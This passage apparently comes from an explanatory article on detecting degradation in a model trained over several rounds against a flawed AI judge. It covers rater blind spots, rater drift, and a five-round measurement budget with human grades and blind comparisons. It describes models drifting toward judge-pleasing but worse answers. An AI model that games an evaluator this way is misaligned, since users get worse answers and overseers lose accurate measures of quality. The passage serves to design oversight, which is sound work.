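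Systematic mistakes are a more serious problem because more ratings won't average them out. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people notice fewer errors in confident answers. If raters in the four-kinds example mistake judge-pleasing answers for excellent ones half the time, measured value peaks in generation 3 instead of 2, and generation 4 appears to be worth 1.34 instead of its true value of 0.74. If they always make this mistake, measured value never falls.

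A developer can estimate this risk by mixing in polished answers that experts know to be wrong and counting how many the raters catch. Ordinary attention checks are too easy for this. Voters in the first round of the *RSI Arena* study passed 100 of 102 checks, but each check only required them to reject an off-topic answer.

Raters' standards may also change between rounds. In Huang and colleagues' ratings, the estimated effect of length on votes rose from 0.17 to 0.39 in about a week, although the uncertainty ranges overlap and the questions and models also changed. Asking people to rate some of the same pairs in every round helps separate changes in the raters from changes in the model.

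### A measurement plan for five rounds

Suppose a developer plans five rounds with the four-kinds judge, doesn't know about its flaw, and wants to stop before the model gets worse. They set aside prompts that the loop never trains on, save the first model and its answers, and collect the following.

| Measurement | Amount | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades for the highest-scored answer in each of 100 groups of 100 | Before each round | Correct the judge if many are poor |
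| Human grades for random current answers | 300 per generation | Pause if their covariance with $e^{r_J}$ is negative |
| Blind comparisons with the first model | 800 per generation | Reject a generation that loses |
| Blind comparisons with the previous model | 800 from generation 2 on | Look for the cause of any loss |
| Repeat ratings of old pairs | 200 per generation | Check whether raters have changed |
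| KL divergence, length, refusals and diversity | All sampled outputs | Collect more labels after a sudden change |

The developer would see the flaw in the first measurement, before training starts, because most of the highest-scored answers would be wrong. If only one answer in 10,000 were wrong but scored highly by the judge, the developer would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one before the first round and a 99% chance before the second.

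Without this measurement, the developer would still stop the loop in time by using the 300 random grades. Even if each grade had random error with a standard deviation of one point, the estimated covariance would be positive for generation 1 in 96% of cases and negative for generation 2 in 99%. The developer would then pause at generation 2, which has the highest average value of any generation.

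Blind comparisons alone would reveal the drift later. Generation 3 would seem about as good as generation 2, and the loss from generation 3 to generation 4 would be statistically significant only about two thirds of the time. Generation 4 would still look better than the first model. Five tests at the 5% level also carry a 23% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. Testing each at the 1% level reduces that chance to 5% but requires about 1,170 comparisons per test instead of 780.

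The full plan takes about 10,700 human judgements, including 500 grades of highest-scored answers, 1,800 random grades and 7,200 blind comparisons. A developer who can't collect that many should first drop the 3,200 comparisons with the previous model, because they are the least likely to detect slow drift and the comparisons with the first model already show whether the loop has been worth running.
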